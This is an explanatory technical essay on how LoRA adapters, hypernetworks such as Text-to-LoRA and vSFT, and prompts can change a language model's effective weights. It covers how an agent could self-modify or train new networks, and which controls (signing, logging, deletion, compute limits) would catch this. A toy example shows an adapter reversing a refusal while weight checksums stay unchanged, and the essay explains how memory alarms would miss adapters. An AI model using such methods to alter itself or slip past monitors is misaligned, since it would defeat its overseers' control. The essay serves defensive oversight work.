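Even one pattern can reverse a decision. Suppose, as a toy example, that a network decides whether to carry out a request by computing two scores, one for refusing and one for complying, and picks the higher one. It uses these weights, to which somebody adds an adapter of rank 1:

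```
W = | 2  1 |    B = | 0 |    A = | 1  0 |    W + BA = | 2  1 |
    | 0  3 |        | 4 |                             | 4  3 |
```

For the input (10, 1), the original network computes a score of 2 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 21 for refusing and 0 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 3 for complying, so it refuses. With the adapter, the score for refusing is still 21, but the score for complying is 4 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 43, so the network complies.

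A checksum that adds up the weights in W gives 6 in both cases. A cryptographic hash would also match, because the file that contains W hasn't changed. To detect the change, a monitor has to check everything the program loads, including A and B.

A developer can also merge an adapter into a network by computing W′ once and saving it in place of W, but the saved file would then no longer match its checksum. If the program merges the two only in working memory, the file on disk still matches and the network still complies.

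### A network that writes adapters

Normally, somebody has to collect examples of a task and train an adapter on them. A hypernetwork can compute the adapter's weights directly. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) presents an early hypernetwork that turned a written description of a task into an adapter for a language model.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, applied the idea to newer chat models. Their system generates an adapter in four steps:

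1. A separate text model converts a description of the task into a list of numbers.
2. The program adds numbers that identify one layer of the language model and one matrix within it.
3. From this input, the hypernetwork computes A and B for that matrix.
4. The program loads the results into the language model, whose original weights stay the same.

The hypernetwork processes all the layers and matrices in one batch, so it produces a complete adapter in a single pass, without calculating gradients or repeating training steps.

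Most of the tests used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights. The adapters modify two matrices in each of its 32 layers. At rank 8, the larger matrix, which is 4,096 by 4,096, takes 65,536 adapter weights and the smaller one takes 40,960, so a full adapter has about 3.4 million weights. At two bytes per weight, it fills 6.8 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the model. A memory-use alarm that could detect a second copy of the model would be unlikely to detect an adapter.

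Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 479 tasks with 128 descriptions each. The hypernetwork generated an adapter from a description, Mistral attempted examples of the task with that adapter, and the training program adjusted the hypernetwork to reduce the errors. The researchers tested the trained hypernetwork on ten benchmarks that were not among the training tasks.

| What Mistral was given | Average score |
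|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.8% |
| A description of the task in the prompt | 60.6% |
| Three solved examples in the prompt | 61.0% |
| One adapter trained on all the training tasks | 66.3% |
| A new adapter from Text-to-LoRA for each benchmark | 67.7% |

The generated adapters raised the average score by 11.9 points. A single fixed adapter raised it by 10.5, so generating a new one for each benchmark added only 1.4 points. On the eight benchmarks where the comparison is complete, adapters trained on examples of the benchmark itself averaged 75.8%, against 73.9% for the generated ones.

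The gain was also small on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that require skills closer to those a system would need to improve itself. The score rose from 37.2% to 39.2%, or about three more problems solved. The training tasks did not include writing code, so a hypernetwork trained for programming might do better.

Results also depend on the description. One test problem gives Seattle 20 sheep, Charleston four times as many, and Toulouse twice as many as Charleston. Mistral correctly worked out 20, 80 and 160, but added them up to 240 instead of 260. It made the same mistake with an adapter generated from the words "solve this task please". With an adapter generated from a fuller description of mathematical reasoning, it got the right answer.

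An adapter generated from a description of the wrong task can make a model perform worse than it would with no adapter. A separate experiment on nine benchmarks used a hypernetwork that had learned to reproduce existing adapters. Mistral averaged 72.2% with adapters generated from new descriptions of the right task, 51.4% with adapters generated from descriptions of other tasks, and about 58% with no adapter. Charakorn and colleagues used descriptions written by GPT-4o mini and expect worse results from users who describe their tasks carelessly.

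### Adapters for documents, skills and feedback

Later systems put more information into the adapter. According to *SHINE* (2026), Text-to-LoRA mostly brings out abilities that the language model already has. SHINE's hypernetwork instead turns a whole text into an adapter, to add facts that may be new to the model or contradict what it learned in training. *Parametric Skills* (2026) does something similar with written descriptions of skills, and *MoEGen* (2026) generates a different adapter for every input.

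The system in *vSFT* (2026) comes closest to an agent that modifies itself. A supervisor comments on the agent's work, and a hypernetwork turns the comments into new adapter weights, which the agent uses on its next attempt. This can happen many times while the agent is in use. If the agent wrote the comments itself, it could change its own weights without reading them or starting a training run.

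*vSFT* also points out that people can store and edit such adapters as text and turn them into weights only when needed. A few sentences in a notes file could therefore be a stored change to the network, if the agent has access to the right hypernetwork.

Access to the original weights matters more for building a hypernetwork than for using one. In *Parametric Skills*, the language model stays frozen during training, but the training program has to run it and backpropagate each error through its weights to the hypernetwork. An agent without this access to its own weights would find it hard to build a hypernetwork for itself, though it could use one supplied by the developer just by sending it text.

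Test-time training also changes weights during use, but with ordinary training steps. Given three solved examples of a puzzle, a program might train an adapter on two of them, check it on the third, attempt the unsolved puzzle and then delete the adapter. Some newer network designs update a small set of weights each time they process a piece of text. Like SEAL, in which a model writes its own training examples, these methods need a procedure that calculates how the weights should change. A developer can lock that procedure or limit how often it runs.

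### Whether a prompt already changes the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that adding a prompt has the same effect on a network's output as a particular small change to its weights. This gives some support to the idea that any prompt modifies the network, as a sentence does when it is turned into an adapter.

A typical language model consists of many blocks. Each contains an attention layer, which combines information from the text so far, and a feedforward network, which processes the result. Let W be the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. For a given token, let a be the output of the attention layer without the prompt and c its output with the prompt. The change in the weights is then:

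ΔW = W(c − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its numbers. To see why it works, apply the changed weights to a. Because aᵀa = ‖a‖², the fraction cancels:

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(c − a) = Wc

The changed network without the prompt therefore passes on exactly the same numbers as the original network with the prompt.

The matrix W from the refusal example can illustrate this. Suppose that a is (1, 0) and c is (1, 2). With the prompt, the original weights give Wc = (4, 6). The formula gives this change:

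```
ΔW = | 2  0 |    W + ΔW = | 4  1 |
     | 6  0 |             | 6  3 |
```

Applied to a, the changed weights also give (4, 6).

ΔW always has rank 1, like the smallest possible adapter, so 8,192 numbers are enough to specify it for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

The proof requires that a is not zero. The formula above is for a single block without skip connections, which are shortcuts that carry a block's input past some of its layers. Dherin and colleagues give a longer version for stacks of blocks that have them. Many other changes to the weights would produce the same output, but the change they give is the smallest by a standard measure of size. They ran their experiments on transformers that learn simple mathematical functions from examples in the prompt.

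In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result to every position in the text, to later blocks, and to layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real language models use. They also tested it only on simple functions, and their version covers generating one token at a time.

A prompt that has the same effect as a weight change still leaves the stored weights unchanged. The computer never calculates ΔW when it answers a question, and Dherin and colleagues describe the update as a computation "never performed on the hardware". The effect ends when the program deletes the prompt.

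ΔW also depends on *a*, which differs from token to token, so in general no single matrix can replace a prompt exactly. Dherin and colleagues tested an approximation, a fixed "thought patch" that compresses a prompt into one change for all tokens. Saving such a patch and loading it in later sessions would make it a stored change.

Counting every prompt as self-modification would also make the term useless for setting rules, because a ban on self-modification would forbid anyone from prompting the model. For safety, it is more useful to ask how long a change lasts and who can make it.

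### Temporary adapters, stored adapters and new networks

A temporary adapter, such as one *MoEGen* generates for a single input, exists only in working memory and disappears after the task. It can still do harm while it is loaded, such as by making the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, as in the toy example. But its improvements do not carry over to the next task unless the agent keeps the text that produced the adapter.

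An adapter saved to disk affects every later session that loads it. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes a legitimate use, in which a device generates a personal adapter from examples of its owner's text. For a self-improving agent, saving an adapter has practically the same effect as editing the weights. The agent can produce the next adapter with the current one loaded, so improvements and faults can accumulate.

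An agent could also train a new network from public code and data. Neither a lock nor an alarm on the original system's files would stop this. The agent would not have copied or changed itself, but it might then have a tool that does what the agent's developers did not want it to do.

The objection is therefore strongest for new networks. With adapters, the original weights still perform almost all the computation, and the developer can decide what the program loads alongside them. Some of the four most obvious precautions apply only in certain cases.

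| Precaution | Temporary adapter | Stored adapter | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat generated weights as executable code | Yes, with automatic approval | Yes, with time for testing | Only on machines the developer controls |
| Log and sign generated weights | Yes | Yes | Only on machines the developer controls |
| Delete them after the task | Yes | No, because the purpose is to keep them | Only copies the developer can find |
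| Restrict computing power | Very little effect | Very little effect if a hypernetwork generates them | Yes for large networks, hardly for small ones |

#### Treating generated weights as code

Computers store adapters as data, but an adapter can change a system's behaviour as much as an edit to its program. Developers can therefore apply the rule that a memory page may be writable or executable, but not both. An account that can write an adapter should not be able to load it. An agent could send a task description to a separate service, and only that service would generate the adapter and pass it to the language model.

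Storing the adapter gives the developer time to test the adapted model before anyone uses it. Reading the adapter's 3.4 million numbers would reveal almost nothing, so the tests have to examine behaviour, for instance whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. The developer should test the adapter with the exact model it will be applied to, because the effect depends on both.

A temporary adapter that the system needs within a second can't be tested extensively. The developer could instead approve the hypernetwork in advance and limit which matrices its adapters may modify. This is like locking a weak interpreter and letting users supply their own lists of steps. The hypernetwork approach is less secure, though, because nobody can list everything a hypernetwork might produce, and even a low-rank adapter can be harmful.

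#### Keeping a record

Turchin suggests recording every change to an AI's program in a blockchain, a log that is very hard to alter. The idea suits an AI that rewrites its code better than one that learns. Adapters partly reduce this difference, because each adapter is a separate file that can be listed in the log and signed by a service.

Suppose an agent uses 10,000 adapters a day, each the size of those in Text-to-LoRA. Storing them all would take 68 gigabytes a day. If each description is 500 characters long, storing the descriptions instead takes only 5 megabytes, and investigators can regenerate any adapter from its description if they have the same version of the hypernetwork. Small rounding differences between machines may change the regenerated adapter's hash, so the log should also include the hash of the adapter the system actually used. For test-time training, a log would need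 the training examples, the settings and the random seed.

The program can reject any adapter that lacks the service's signature, which would stop an agent from loading one it had trained elsewhere. As with signed builds, a valid signature would not rule out a harmful input, in this case a misleading description given to the service.

#### Deleting weights after the task

Turchin proposes resetting memory between tasks to prevent long-term planning. This would also stop temporary adapters from persisting after their task. The reset would also have to erase the descriptions and any feedback, since a hypernetwork could use them to generate the same weights again.

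The on-device system in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* could instead keep the adapter and delete the parts of the hypernetwork that the device no longer needs. The device would then have one fixed adapter and no ready way to generate another. This may be a good compromise for a personal assistant, but it would not suit an agent that is meant to adapt to each new task.

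Neither kind of deletion affects a network that the agent has copied to another computer, so the developer has to block the copying first.

#### Restricting computing power

Limits on computing power do little to stop a hypernetwork from producing adapters, since each adapter takes a single pass through a network much smaller than the language model. They do more to prevent the training of new networks, though how much depends on the network's size. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The table assumes one chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

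| New network | Training text | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million weights | 10 billion tokens | 3 × 10¹⁹ | about 21 hours |
| 8 billion weights | 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | about 57 years |

The network in the second row is roughly the scale of Llama 3.1 8B, the model on Taalas's chip. An agent that can use one chip for a day could train the network in the first row but not the one in the second. Networks that recognise handwriting, like those in Sheng and Padmanabhan's experiment, need so little computing power that no practical limit would stop an agent from training them.

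An agent can avoid most of this computation by downloading an open model and training an adapter for it. A developer who relies on limits on computing power should therefore also control which weights the agent can download.
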